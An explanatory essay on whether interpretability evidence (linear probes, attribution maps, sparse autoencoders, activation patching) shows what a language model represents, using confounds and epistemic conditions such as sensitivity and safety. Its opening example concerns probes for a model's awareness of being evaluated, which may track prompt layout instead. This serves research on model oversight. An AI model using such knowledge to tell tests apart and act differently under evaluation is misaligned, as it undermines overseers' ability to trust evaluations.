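# Whether interpretability evidence that a confound could equally produce establishes what a model represents

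## Probes, attribution maps and causal traces

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues used a simple classifier to separate test prompts from real users' requests, based on the numbers a language model computes between its input and its output. They took the classifier's success as a sign that the model can tell when it is being tested. But test prompts also tend to look like exam questions, as Devbunova points out in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), so a classifier that responded only to the layout might have succeeded too.

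The same doubt can arise over many claims in the field. Researchers have reported that networks represent the truth of a statement, the position of the pieces on a game board or the mood of a review, and the evidence usually comes from one of a few techniques. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sorts these techniques by their starting point. With some, researchers start with a concept already in mind and look for the part of the network that corresponds to it, while with others they start with the parts and try to work out what each one does.

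### Hidden states and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first looks up each token's embedding, which is a vector, or ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 in OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and 80 in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the Meta model that Nguyen and colleagues examined. Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the end of the text into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

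A hidden state, or activation, is the vector of numbers a network computes at one layer and one position while processing an input. An 80-layer model therefore computes 4,000 hidden states for a 50-token prompt. Each has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

Layers do not overwrite the vector they receive. Each one computes something from it and adds the result back. Leaving aside a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the hidden state after layer l as

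hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(h′ₗ),

where h′ₗ stands for the sum of the first two terms. Working back to the start gives the embedding h₀ plus everything that the attention modules and MLPs have added up to layer l. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all the layers communicate through it. Whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it. This is why a researcher can look for a property halfway up the network, well before the model has produced any output.

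A single entry of a hidden state h need not mean anything by itself. If one rotated the whole stream, together with every matrix that acts on it, the model would behave exactly as before, so Elhage and colleagues conclude that no set of axes is special. Researchers work mostly with directions instead. A direction is a list of weights w, one for each entry of h, and the dot product w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … measures how far the state extends along it. According to the linear representation hypothesis, concepts correspond to directions, and the dot product measures roughly how strongly a concept is present. The strong version of the hypothesis covers all concepts, and the weak version covers only some.

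### Probes

A probe is a small classifier or regressor that predicts a property of the input from the model's hidden states. The property that the researcher claims to find there is the target. In the commonest design, the linear probe, every hidden state receives a score

score = w·h + b,

where w is a direction and b is a constant that shifts the dividing line. For a yes-or-no property, a score above zero counts as yes.

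Building a probe takes labelled examples. To probe for sentiment, a researcher might gather two thousand product reviews, mark each one as positive or negative, run the model on them without altering its weights, and record the hidden states at a chosen layer. Devbunova finds w and b by logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), and adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible, usually with a penalty on large values in w. Nguyen and colleagues use a simpler method, in which w is the average hidden state of one class minus the average hidden state of the other, scaled to a standard length.

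Researchers also choose which token positions a probe uses. Devbunova records the state at the last token, where attention can have gathered information from the entire prompt, while Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, averages the states over the text's tokens. Researchers commonly fit a separate probe at each of several layers and compare the results.

With more than two classes, the probe has one list of weights per class. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe, which receives the states for "The cat meows for dinner" one token at a time and should return determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun. If the target is a quantity, such as a year or a distance, the score is the prediction. Some researchers replace the linear formula with a small neural network, which can detect properties that no single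 direction captures.

A linear probe on a large model has thousands of adjustable weights, enough to fit a small training set very closely. Researchers therefore evaluate the probe on held-out data, which are examples not used to fit it.

The simplest measure of a probe's success is accuracy, the share of examples it classifies correctly. Accuracy depends on where the threshold lies and on how common each class is. If 90 per cent of the examples are positive, a rule that always answers "positive" is right 90 per cent of the time. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends on neither. The curve plots the share of positive examples that score above the threshold against the share of negative examples that do, as the threshold varies. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties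 counting half. Guessing gives 0.5, and ranking every positive example above every negative one gives 1.

Suppose that three positive examples score 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and three negative ones score 0.9, −0.5 and −1.2. The positive example scores higher in eight of the nine positive-negative pairs, all except 0.3 against 0.9, so AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Accuracy with the threshold at zero is 5/6, or about 0.83.

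When a probe predicts a quantity, its accuracy is usually measured by R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's total squared error to that of a rule that always predicts the average. If the true values are 2, 4, 6 and 8 and the probe predicts 3, 4, 5 and 8, the probe's total squared error is 2, the rule's is 20, and R² is 0.9. An R² of zero means the probe does no better than the rule, and on held-out data R² can fall below zero.

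A probe succeeds when a formula of a certain kind, applied to the hidden states at a certain layer, predicts the labels of new examples. This shows that the target is decodable by that kind of probe, whether or not the model uses it. Researchers usually conclude that the model represents the target. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, infer from their probes' performance that current models "internally represent this distinction" between testing and deployment. Davies and Khakzar spell out the strong form of the assumption behind this inference, which is that a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict that property from the model's hidden states.

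### Attribution maps

An attribution map scores each feature of an input, such as a pixel or a text token, by its influence on a single prediction. The early examples explained image classifiers and were called saliency maps. Davies and Khakzar write that before large pretrained models dominated the field, "interpretation" and "explanation" most often meant methods of this kind.

Many of these methods use gradients. For example, a classifier might give a photograph a score for "dog". The gradient of that score with respect to one pixel is the rate at which the score changes as the pixel brightens. If the gradient is 0.3, brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.003. One backward pass through the network computes the gradient for every pixel, and the researcher lays the values over the photograph as a heat map. Words have no brightness, so for text the researcher can take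 the gradient with respect to each token's embedding and reduce it to one number, for instance by computing its dot product with the embedding.

Other methods change the input and run the network again. LIME, for example, fits a simple model to the network's outputs on many altered copies of the input, and SHAP averages a feature's contribution across different combinations of the other features. The same methods can be applied to parts of hidden states instead of pixels or words, which produces a graph of influences among the network's components.

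A gradient map shows that, around a given input, the output responds more strongly to small changes in some features than in others. Researchers tend to conclude from this that the network based its answer on the highlighted features. When the highlighted region makes sense to a human viewer, they often go on to say that the network has learned to recognise what is in it. For example, they may take a bright patch over a dog's head as a sign that the classifier has found the dog.

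### Sparse autoencoders

A probe needs labels, so it can find only what the researcher thought to label. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained without labels on the hidden states of a larger one, to find directions that a person can interpret. It is based on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent more concepts than its hidden states have dimensions, provided each concept is rarely active.

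The autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns a hidden state h into a much longer list of values z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on, most of them zero. The decoder holds a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, one for each value, and tries to rebuild the hidden state as a weighted sum:

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

In the standard version, training makes the following quantity as small as possible on average over a large body of text:

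‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + |z₃| + …).

The first term grows when the reconstruction is poor, and the second grows when the autoencoder draws heavily on many directions. The constant λ sets their relative weight. A popular variant drops the second term and keeps only the k largest values, with k commonly between 32 and 150, as Barez and colleagues report. The dictionary is much larger than k. For hidden states with 4,096 entries, a dictionary eight times as long contains 32,768 directions.

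These dictionary directions come without names, so a person or another language model names each one by reading the passages on which it is most active and describing what they have in common. The researcher observes that a few directions at a time are enough to rebuild the hidden states approximately, and that a given direction is active on passages with a shared theme. Researchers tend to conclude that the direction is one of the model's own features, and that the model represents the concept in the description.

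### Activation patching

In activation patching, a researcher replaces a hidden state in one run of a model with the corresponding state from another run and measures how the output changes. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate it with the prompts "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". The researcher runs the model on the Italian prompt and saves its hidden states. They then run it on the French prompt, swap in the saved Italian state at one layer and one position, and let the rest of the computation proceed as normal. If the answer moves from "Paris" towards "Rome", the swapped state affected the answer.

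To put a number on this, the researcher chooses a measure M of the output, often the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other. The effect of the patch is

effect = M(normal run) − M(patched run).

If "Paris" leads "Rome" by 4 in the normal run and trails it by 3 in the patched run, the effect is 7. Repeating the swap at every layer and position produces a chart of where the replacement matters. Because the two prompts differ only in the country, the chart covers only that difference and leaves out whatever they share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. Some researchers insert zeros or the model's average state instead of a state from another prompt. Causal tracing is the form of activation patching in which the researcher corrupts the input, then restores clean states one at a time.

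In a patching experiment, researchers observe how much the output changes after a particular replacement. They tend to conclude that the patched location carries the information that distinguishes the two inputs, and that the model uses this information to produce its answer. This is a causal claim about the network, which a probe alone does not test, so Barez and colleagues recommend following a probe with an intervention.

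### Confounds and nuisance attributes

Each of these conclusions attributes the observed result, whether a classifier's success or a change in output, to the model representing the target. A confound is another possible cause of the same result. It may lie in the data, as when test prompts share the layout of an exam. It may also lie in the method, as when a probe computes the target from other information in the hidden state, or when an intervention itself creates the effect the researcher hoped to detect.

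A confound in the data is often a nuisance attribute, which is a named property of the input that is distinct from the target but may be correlated with it. In Klein's example of restaurant reviews, the target is the reviewer's opinion of the service. The reviewer's opinion of the food is a nuisance attribute, since people who enjoyed the meal often speak well of the waiter too. Which property is the nuisance depends on the claim, so for a researcher who wants to measure opinions of the food, it would be the opinion of the service.

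A nuisance attribute becomes a confound for a probe when it correlates with the target in the examples. Another of Klein's cases uses a collection of short biographies, with profession (surgeon or nurse) as the target and gender as the nuisance attribute. In that collection, 85 per cent of the surgeons are men and 91 per cent of the nurses are women. With equal numbers of surgeons and nurses, a classifier that used only gender would identify the right profession for 88 per cent of the people.

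## What it takes for a model to represent something

Suppose a probe predicts profession from a model's hidden states, even on biographies where gender does not predict profession. A researcher who concludes that the model represents profession could mean any of four things. The weakest is that profession can be decoded from the hidden states. The second is that profession is easier to read from the hidden states than from the text. The third is that later layers use the information to produce the output. The fourth is that certain states have the function of standing for profession, in which case they can also be wrong, for instance by marking a woman who is a surgeon as a nurse.

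In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) draw similar distinctions across neuroscience, computer science and philosophy, and find that researchers disagree about which properties a representation needs. Machine-learning researchers often call any hidden state a representation, while philosophers usually keep the word for parts of a system whose function is to encode something. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that explanations of model behaviour rely on this narrower meaning.

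### How each claim can fail

Decodability fails if the probe's success does not carry over to new examples. It can appear to hold when the test examples overlap with the training examples, or when some other attribute happens to correlate with the target in one dataset. Even when it does hold, it shows only that the information is present, in the way that a person's heart rate carries information about how excited they are. Baker and colleagues point out that a single cell in the visual cortex may carry information about an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a patch of texture at once. Information alone does not establish which of these the cell represents.

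A hidden state can make a property easier to read, but by a theorem called the data-processing inequality, it cannot contain more information about that property than the input does. The signals leaving the retina, for example, carry information about which object a person is looking at, but only a complicated decoder could extract it. Later brain areas hold that information in a form that a linear decoder can read. The claim that a language model's hidden states make a property easier to read fails if an equally simple probe does just as well on the words of the prompt, so testing the claim requires that probe's score as a baseline.

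A claim that a model uses a property is false if the property has no effect on later layers. Tests of such a claim can mislead because almost any large disturbance to a hidden state will change the output, whether or not the model was using the property.

Even when a model uses a state, a claim about the state's function can be wrong, because the state may perform its function by tracking something else. Baker and colleagues imagine a brain area that responds identically to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces. Judged only by the information it carries, the area makes no mistake, since it correctly indicates "a face or something like one". We can say that it mistook an outlet for a face only if its function is to detect faces. The main confound is therefore another property that would be equally useful for the system to track.

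### Properties that the training task did not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a probe can find a property that a network did not need to learn. They trained small networks, simpler than transformers, to classify whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. To make tense useless for this task, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, about 70,000 of the 393,000 training pairs. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on equally large samples of the full set. They then probed all the networks for tense, using sentences in both the past and the present.

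In one type of network, the probe correctly identified the tense of 82.9 per cent of sentences after ordinary training and 82.8 per cent after training on the past tense alone. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The researchers repeated the experiment for two other properties, whether the subject was singular or plural and whether the object was. Across four types of network and all three properties, the probe's accuracy never differed by more than 2.7 percentage points between the two kinds of training.

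Much of the probes' success was due to the networks' initial word vectors, which came from earlier training on other text. When the researchers started from random vectors instead, accuracy on tense in the same type of network fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent. In the main experiment, a network that only added up its word vectors did about as well on tense as those that read the words in order. So there is little sign that reading the words in order made tense easier for the probes to detect.

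Even with random starting vectors, the probes did better than chance, and again the kind of training made little difference. In another test, the networks had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a "c" at a random place in half the strings, where it had no bearing on the answer, and a probe could still detect the letter well above chance.

A network can therefore encode a property that its task does not require. This does not show that the network ignores the property, which the researchers did not test directly. Their sorting by tense also agreed with an established set of labels only 89 per cent of the time, so a few present-tense sentences probably remained.

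### Removing a property from BERT

A more direct test of use is to take the property away and see what happens. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a Google language model that learns by filling in hidden words. They fitted a linear probe to BERT's final hidden states and then removed the directions on which the probe relied. For a single direction w of length 1, the altered state is

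h′ = h − (w·h)w.

The dot product w·h′ is then zero, so the probe gets no information from that direction. Other directions may still encode the property, so the researchers fitted a new probe to the altered states and repeated the process until a linear probe did no better than always guessing the most common class. Finally, they passed the altered states to BERT's word-prediction layer and counted how often the model still predicted the right word.

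Removing directions does damage regardless of what information they carry, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions as a control. BERT's word accuracy was about 94 per cent before any removal. All the figures below are percentages, except the number of directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the commonest class | Directions removed | Word accuracy after random removal | Word accuracy after targeted removal |
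|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Removing part-of-speech information from BERT harmed its performance far more than removing random directions did, which is good evidence that BERT uses part of speech or something closely tied to it. Phrase boundaries were also easy to decode, but removing them did no harm. Across the six properties, a probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property harmed performance.

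Some individual results are weaker than this overall pattern. Elazar and colleagues count grammatical relations among the properties that BERT uses, but removing them took out 738 of the state's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random did nearly as much damage. The researchers also tried restoring each property by supplying its correct labels and retraining the output layer. Word accuracy returned to more than 92 per cent for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 74 per cent, so removing them had evidently removed other information too.

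The result for phrase boundaries also depends on the set-up. In this test, the input included the word BERT was predicting. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 57.7 per cent before anything was removed. Removing information about phrase starts then lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, and removing information about phrase ends lowered it by 1.5. Removing random directions lowered it by 0.3 and 0.4 points respectively, so BERT may make slight use of phrase boundaries. The experiment altered only the final states, so BERT may also use them in earlier layers, as Elazar and colleagues suggest.

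### Steering without decoding

Nadaf (2026) later found a mismatch in the other direction. *Steerable but Not Decodable* studied twelve tasks, such as naming a country's capital, in six models with seven to nine billion parameters. For each task, Nadaf computed a function vector by taking the average hidden state on prompts with worked examples and subtracting the average on prompts without them. Adding a multiple of this vector to the hidden state often makes a model perform the task without any examples.

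Nadaf used the logit lens to check whether the answer was already readable in the hidden states. This method converts a state from an earlier layer into token scores with the model's own final matrix, so the researcher does not have to train a probe. An answer counted as readable if it was among the ten highest-scoring tokens.

Nadaf expected to find cases where the answer was readable but steering failed. With a threshold of 10 per cent for both measures, only 3 of the 72 combinations of task and model fitted this description, while in 10 steering worked but the answer was not readable. The widest gap for capitals was in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering produced the right answer 88 per cent of the time and the logit lens recovered it in at most 5.6 per cent of cases at any layer.

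Nadaf also trained a small neural network as a probe, which is a stronger decoder than the logit lens. The probe recovered the answer in five of the ten cases, so in those five the information was present in a form that the logit lens could not read. No decoder that Nadaf tried recovered the answer in the other five.

However, the two measures are not strictly comparable. The logit lens score depended on a single token in runs without steering, while the steering score depended on text that the model generated with steering, at the best layer and strength. The vector also need not contain the answer. Nadaf thinks it encodes something more like an instruction, such as "give the capital", which later layers carry out. Consistent with this, when Nadaf converted the vectors themselves into token scores, correct answers made up no more than 3.5 per cent of the top fifty tokens on average in any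 model. A vector can therefore control behaviour even when the answer is not readable from the hidden states. The experiment does not show whether a model can use a property that no probe could find.

Nadaf cites a similar 2025 finding by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov that, in sparse autoencoders, the directions that respond to a concept in the input are rarely the ones that steer the output towards it.

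### Standing for something and getting it wrong

None of these experiments tests whether a hidden state can misrepresent a property. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) makes this possibility one of three conditions on representation, all widely supported among philosophers of cognitive science. A set of hidden states represents a property if the states carry information about it, the system uses that information to perform a task, and a state could in principle misrepresent the property.

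Harding gives the example of a version of BERT that judges whether sentences are grammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room." One possible explanation is that BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation only makes sense if BERT's hidden states can misrepresent a word's part of speech, which is different from carrying no information about it.

Harding proposes a test for each condition. For information, the measure is

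I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property Z, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the hidden state is known. A probe's expected prediction loss can never be lower than H(Z | h), so a successful probe guarantees a minimum amount of information. If a property has two equally common values, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with an expected loss of 0.3 bits shows that the states carry at least 0.7 bits about it.

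To test whether a model uses a property, a researcher alters a hidden state so that probes for that property become less certain, while probes for other properties give roughly the same predictions. If the model uses the property, its output should then get worse in a way that reflects the loss of that information. After "the man with the children", for example, a model might give "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If it relies on whether the subject is singular, removing that information should bring the two closer to 50 per cent each. A change to 99 per cent "was" and 1 per cent "were" would not count, because it affects tense rather than number. This test is stricter than a comparison with random directions, which controls for the amount of damage but not for which other properties are damaged.

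To test for misrepresentation, the researcher corrects the state instead. If BERT rejected the sentence because it represented "waltzes" as a verb, then changing the state until the probes classify the word as a noun should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence.

Each condition has drawn objections. Almost everyone agrees that the information condition is too weak on its own, but requiring it may also exclude too much. Baker and colleagues mention brain activity that researchers interpret as a mouse imagining a route it has never taken. There is no current fact for this activity to correlate with.

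Use is hard to establish because nobody knows exactly how later layers read a hidden state. Harding uses simple probes as stand-ins for those layers and accepts that it is an open question which probes qualify. A researcher also cannot check every other property that an intervention might disturb.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects that Harding ties representation to one task at a time. A map of Toronto helps its owner travel between any two points in the city, and Yetman holds that an account of representation should explain that whole range of behaviour. Yetman instead proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables behaviour related to the feature that holds up under small changes in circumstances, and the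 state helps cause that behaviour.

Yetman argues that if a small probe can extract information, the system can probably exploit it, since a large network could learn anything that a small probe can. But a network's existing weights may not respond to everything the network could learn. The results for phrase boundaries in BERT show why this matters, and they mean that a claim about what a model represents must rest mostly on Yetman's conditions on behaviour and causal role.

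Yetman drops the condition about misrepresentation because a system can succeed with an inaccurate representation and fail with an accurate one. A driver who stays on the highways will do well with a map that gets all the other streets wrong, while a driver who reads an accurate map the wrong way round will get lost. These examples are a stronger objection to Harding's test than to the condition itself. The faulty map does misrepresent the side streets, as the condition allows, but correcting the map would not help a driver who never uses those streets, so the test would not detect the error.

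Another question is what gives a hidden state its function. The philosopher Nicholas Shea traces functions to processes such as natural selection and learning. But a language model may go through several stages of training with different objectives, and people then use it for tasks it wasn't trained to do. Harding avoids this problem by letting the researcher specify the task. Even then, two properties may be so closely correlated in the training data that no intervention can change one without the other. Harding allows that in some such cases there may be no fact about which one the model represents.

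## Evidence that would look the same if the claim were false

Take again the claim that a model represents being tested, when the exam-like layout of the test prompts could have produced the probe's result. Let T be the target, E the positive result and C the confound. A sceptic can then argue as follows:

1. The researcher believes that the model represents T because of E.
2. If only C had been present, E would have occurred anyway.
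3. Nothing else that the researcher knows rules out C.
4. Therefore, the researcher does not know that the model represents T.

The model may still represent T, in which case the researcher's belief is true. But the researcher would have believed the same thing if the model had responded only to the layout, so they would be right by luck, like someone who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to show the correct time.

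The argument works only if C is a rival to the claim. If the researcher claims only that a linear probe can tell these two collections of prompts apart, the claim is true even if the probe relies on the layout. The layout becomes a rival once the researcher makes a claim about what the model represents. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a related gap between the quantity a claim is about and the quantity the method recovers, as when a researcher infers from a probe's accuracy that the model uses the information the probe detects.

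Even if all three premises are true, they don't establish the conclusion on their own, because people know many things from evidence that a strange enough accident could also have produced. The argument needs a further principle about which possible accidents undermine knowledge. Philosophers have proposed several, mostly with everyday beliefs in mind. The closest published applications address other questions about machine learning. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) applies one of the principles to beliefs that people form from a system's outputs, and *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) draws on another to motivate a way of explaining automated decisions. The application to claims about what a model represents is new here.

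### Sensitivity

The best-known principle, which philosophers call the sensitivity condition, comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Knowledge and Scepticism* (1988). On his account, a person S knows a proposition p only if this is true: "If p were not true, S would not believe that p."

The condition concerns what would have been the case if p had been false or, in the usual picture, those worlds where p is false that are most like the actual world. It does not cover every conceivable way p could be false. Nozick can know that he is awake and sitting on a chair in Jerusalem, because if he weren't, he would be standing, asleep or in a neighbouring town, and would not believe that he was sitting there. He would be fooled if he were floating in a tank while scientists stimulated his brain, but that is not what would have happened if he had left his chair.

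Nozick also requires that S would believe p if p were true. A researcher who tries one layer out of 80, and happens to pick the only one where the target is decodable, might fail this condition, because the model could easily have represented the target without the researcher finding out.

The simple version of sensitivity has a well-known problem. Alspector-Kelly's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Epistemic Closure*, illustrates it with an example of Nozick's. A grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he were ill, the family would keep him away and tell her he was fine, so she would still believe it. Yet she surely knows that he is well, because she can see him. Nozick therefore requires that if p were false and S used the same method, S would not come to believe p by that method. The grandmother meets this condition, because if she looked at her grandson when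 he was sick, she would see that he was sick.

The philosopher Fred Dretske applies the condition to a person's reason for a belief instead of the belief itself. On his view, a person knows a claim is true only if they would not have had that reason if the claim had been false. This version is the easiest to apply to experiments, where the result is the reason. A result is sensitive to a claim if it would have been different had the claim been false.

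The sceptic's argument therefore also needs the premise that C would or might have been present if the model had not represented T. It is not enough that C alone would have produced E.

### Painted mules and fake barns

In Dretske's most famous example, a zoo visitor sees a striped animal in the zebra enclosure. Dretske thinks the visitor knows it is a zebra, because if it were not, it would be something like a rhino, which looks quite different. But the visitor has not washed the animal or tested its DNA, so a mule painted to look like a zebra would fool them. Dretske concludes that the visitor knows the animal is a zebra but does not know it is not a painted mule.

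Other philosophers explain such cases by saying that knowledge requires ruling out only the relevant alternatives. Goldman (1976) suggests that a person knows something if they can distinguish it from those alternatives. Stine (1976) holds that a painted mule is not a relevant alternative in an honest zoo under normal circumstances.

On Nozick's test, an alternative is relevant if it would or might have been the case had the belief been false. Henry is driving through the countryside, sees a barn and believes that it is one. Without his knowing it, the area is full of papier-mâché copies that look just like barns from the road. Most philosophers would say that Henry does not know he is looking at a barn, even though he is. Nozick's test explains this, because if the object in the field were not a barn, it might well have been one of the copies. The copies would not be a relevant alternative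 if they were all in another country, since the object would not then have been one of them.

The copies undermine Henry's knowledge even though he has never heard of them. Layout can undermine a probing result in the same way, even if the researcher never thought to check for it.

### How near a confound is

An alternative explanation of evidence about a model is near if it often occurs in data and models of the kind under study. In a balanced sample of Klein's biographies, for example, gender alone would identify the right profession for 88 per cent of people. A probe that relied on gender is therefore a near alternative to one that detects profession. This alternative would be much more remote in a collection where half of the surgeons and half of the nurses were women.

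The plausibility of an alternative explanation also depends on what networks tend to learn. Ravichander and colleagues found that their networks encoded tense even when it was useless for the task. So whenever a researcher infers from a probe that a network uses a property, a plausible alternative is that the network encodes the property without using it.

If the confound comes from the method, its importance depends on how often the method gives a positive result when the target is absent. In Elazar and colleagues' experiment, removing 738 random directions ruined BERT's word predictions, so general damage is a plausible explanation for any drop after a removal of that size. It is an unlikely explanation when only 22 directions are removed, since that did almost no harm. It is also unlikely that a trained model is really a network with random weights, because nobody doubts that it was trained,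 though such networks can be useful for comparison.

How often a confound occurs is an imperfect guide, partly because the frequency depends on which cases count as similar. Exam layout, for example, may be a rare confound among text datasets in general but a very common one among those that pair benchmark questions with users' messages. Epistemologists have the same difficulty with methods of forming beliefs, because a method's error rate depends on whether they describe it broadly ("by sight") or narrowly ("by sight, at close range, in good light").

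An unlikely event can still be one that could easily have happened. A lottery ticket has a tiny chance of winning, but it would win if the balls had fallen slightly differently. Most people would say that the holder does not know the ticket will lose, however small its chance of winning. Similarly, a researcher who knows only that few data sets contain a certain flaw has good reason to be confident that their own does not, but has not yet learned anything about that data set in particular.

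### Safety

Many philosophers have replaced sensitivity with a condition called safety. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* gives the main versions. For Ernest Sosa, a belief is safe if it would be true if the person held it. Duncan Pritchard considers only possible worlds where the person forms the belief in the same way, and requires the belief to be true in all the very close ones and most of the other nearby ones.

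This condition can look like sensitivity in reverse, but a case can meet one and fail the other. Suppose a laboratory trains a network on millions of chess games, written as lists of moves, and a probe recovers the position of the pieces from the hidden states. Training on so many games always leads this kind of network to represent the position. Only a file error that replaced the games with a few dozen repeated openings could have prevented it. The network would then have learned only which opening it was reading and how many moves had been played. The probe could still have recovered the position from those two facts, because the test games came from the same file. The laboratory has excellent checks against such errors, but the researcher doesn't know about them.

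The researcher's belief that the network represents the position is not sensitive, because the researcher would still have held it if it were false. The file error would have been what made it false, and the probe would have succeeded anyway. But the belief is safe, meaning it could not easily have been false, because the network represents the position in every nearby world.

The probe does not make the belief safe, because the belief would have been just as safe if the researcher had based it on a horoscope. Alspector-Kelly raises the same problem for beliefs that are safe only because the world in which they are false is so distant. Piller (2019) goes further in *Beware of Safety*, arguing that having safely true beliefs serves no recognisable purpose, since people want to be able to get the right answer, whatever it is. In a case like this, sensitivity is therefore more informative than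 safety about what a result establishes.

Safety does better than sensitivity in other cases. Suppose a model represents being tested, and a researcher believes this because a probe succeeded. If the model had not represented being tested, the most likely reason would be that its training had stopped early, and the probe would have failed. The researcher's belief is therefore sensitive, since sensitivity depends only on the nearest way for the claim to be false. But suppose that in a slightly more distant, still nearby world, the model learned only about layout and the probe succeeded anyway. The belief is then not safe, because the researcher holds it in that world and is wrong. A good test must therefore be able to detect every near confound, not only the nearest.

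### Objections to sensitivity

The most common objection concerns closure, the principle that someone who knows P, and believes Q because P implies it, also knows Q. Nozick and Dretske both reject closure. In Dretske's example, the visitor knows that the animal is a zebra but doesn't know that it isn't a painted mule, even though being a zebra implies not being a painted mule.

A probing study can have the same structure. Suppose a researcher has matched the layout of the prompts and excluded every other near confound. If the model had not represented T, the probe would have failed. But if a colleague had secretly replaced the hidden states with numbers computed from the labels, the probe would have succeeded whatever the model represented. The researcher then knows that the model represents T but does not know that the result isn't due to a colleague's fraud, a combination many philosophers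 find absurd.

Alspector-Kelly replies that it sounds much less odd when someone else reports it. A traveller reads on a timetable that a train leaves in half an hour, then goes to buy coffee. Their spouse asks a ticket agent, who confirms the timetable has not changed. The spouse can sensibly say that the traveller knows when the train leaves but does not know that the timetable is still correct.

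A more technical objection, which is harder to answer, is that Nozick's theory is inconsistent as he wrote it. Let P be "the model represents T" and let Q be "the success is due to fraud and the model does not represent T". Nozick accepts that someone who knows P can infer "P or not-Q" and know that as well. Because Q implies that P is false, "P or not-Q" is logically equivalent to "not-Q", and Nozick also accepts that knowledge carries over between equivalent statements. The researcher would then know that there was no such fraud, which Nozick denies. Later versions of the idea avoid the problem, and Roush (2012), in *Sensitivity and Closure*, argues that a probabilistic account keeps the benefits of closure.

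None of this helps a researcher who has left a near confound untested. If closure holds, anyone who knows that the model represents T, and draws the obvious inference, also knows that C alone did not produce the result. A researcher who cannot know this about C therefore does not know that the model represents T. Closure strengthens the sceptic's argument and could even extend it to remote confounds such as fraud, whereas sensitivity limits it to near ones.

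Saul Kripke's objection is a variation on Henry's barn in which the fake barns in the area are never red, and Henry sees a red barn. His belief that it is a red barn is sensitive, since nothing else there would look like a red barn, but his belief that it is a barn is not. If it were not a barn, it might have been a fake of another colour, and he would still have taken it for a barn. He would then know that it is a red barn without knowing that it is a barn.

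The same could happen with layers. Suppose a probe at layer 40 would have failed if the model had not represented T there, but a probe at layer 10 would have succeeded on layout alone. Under the sensitivity condition, the researcher would know that the model represents T at layer 40 but not that it represents T somewhere. Defenders of sensitivity reply that the researcher's reason for the belief must stay the same when the condition is applied. The researcher infers "somewhere" from the result at layer 40, and a result at layer 10 would be a different reason.

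That reply removes the contradiction but makes the condition too easy to meet. Henry knows nothing about the colours of the fakes and would have been fooled by the next fake down the road, so most people would say that he does not know he is looking at a barn of any colour. If the researcher had no reason to choose layer 40, they were lucky too. They need evidence that layout could not have produced the result at the layer they chose.

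Other objections involve ordinary predictions. Sosa describes someone in a high-rise building who drops a bag of rubbish down the chute. They seem to know it will soon be in the basement, but if it failed to get there because it snagged on the way, they would still believe it had arrived. Jonathan Vogel's example is a glass of iced lemonade left on a patio for four hours at 95 degrees Fahrenheit. Its owner knows the ice has melted, but would still believe this if someone had quietly moved the glass to the fridge.

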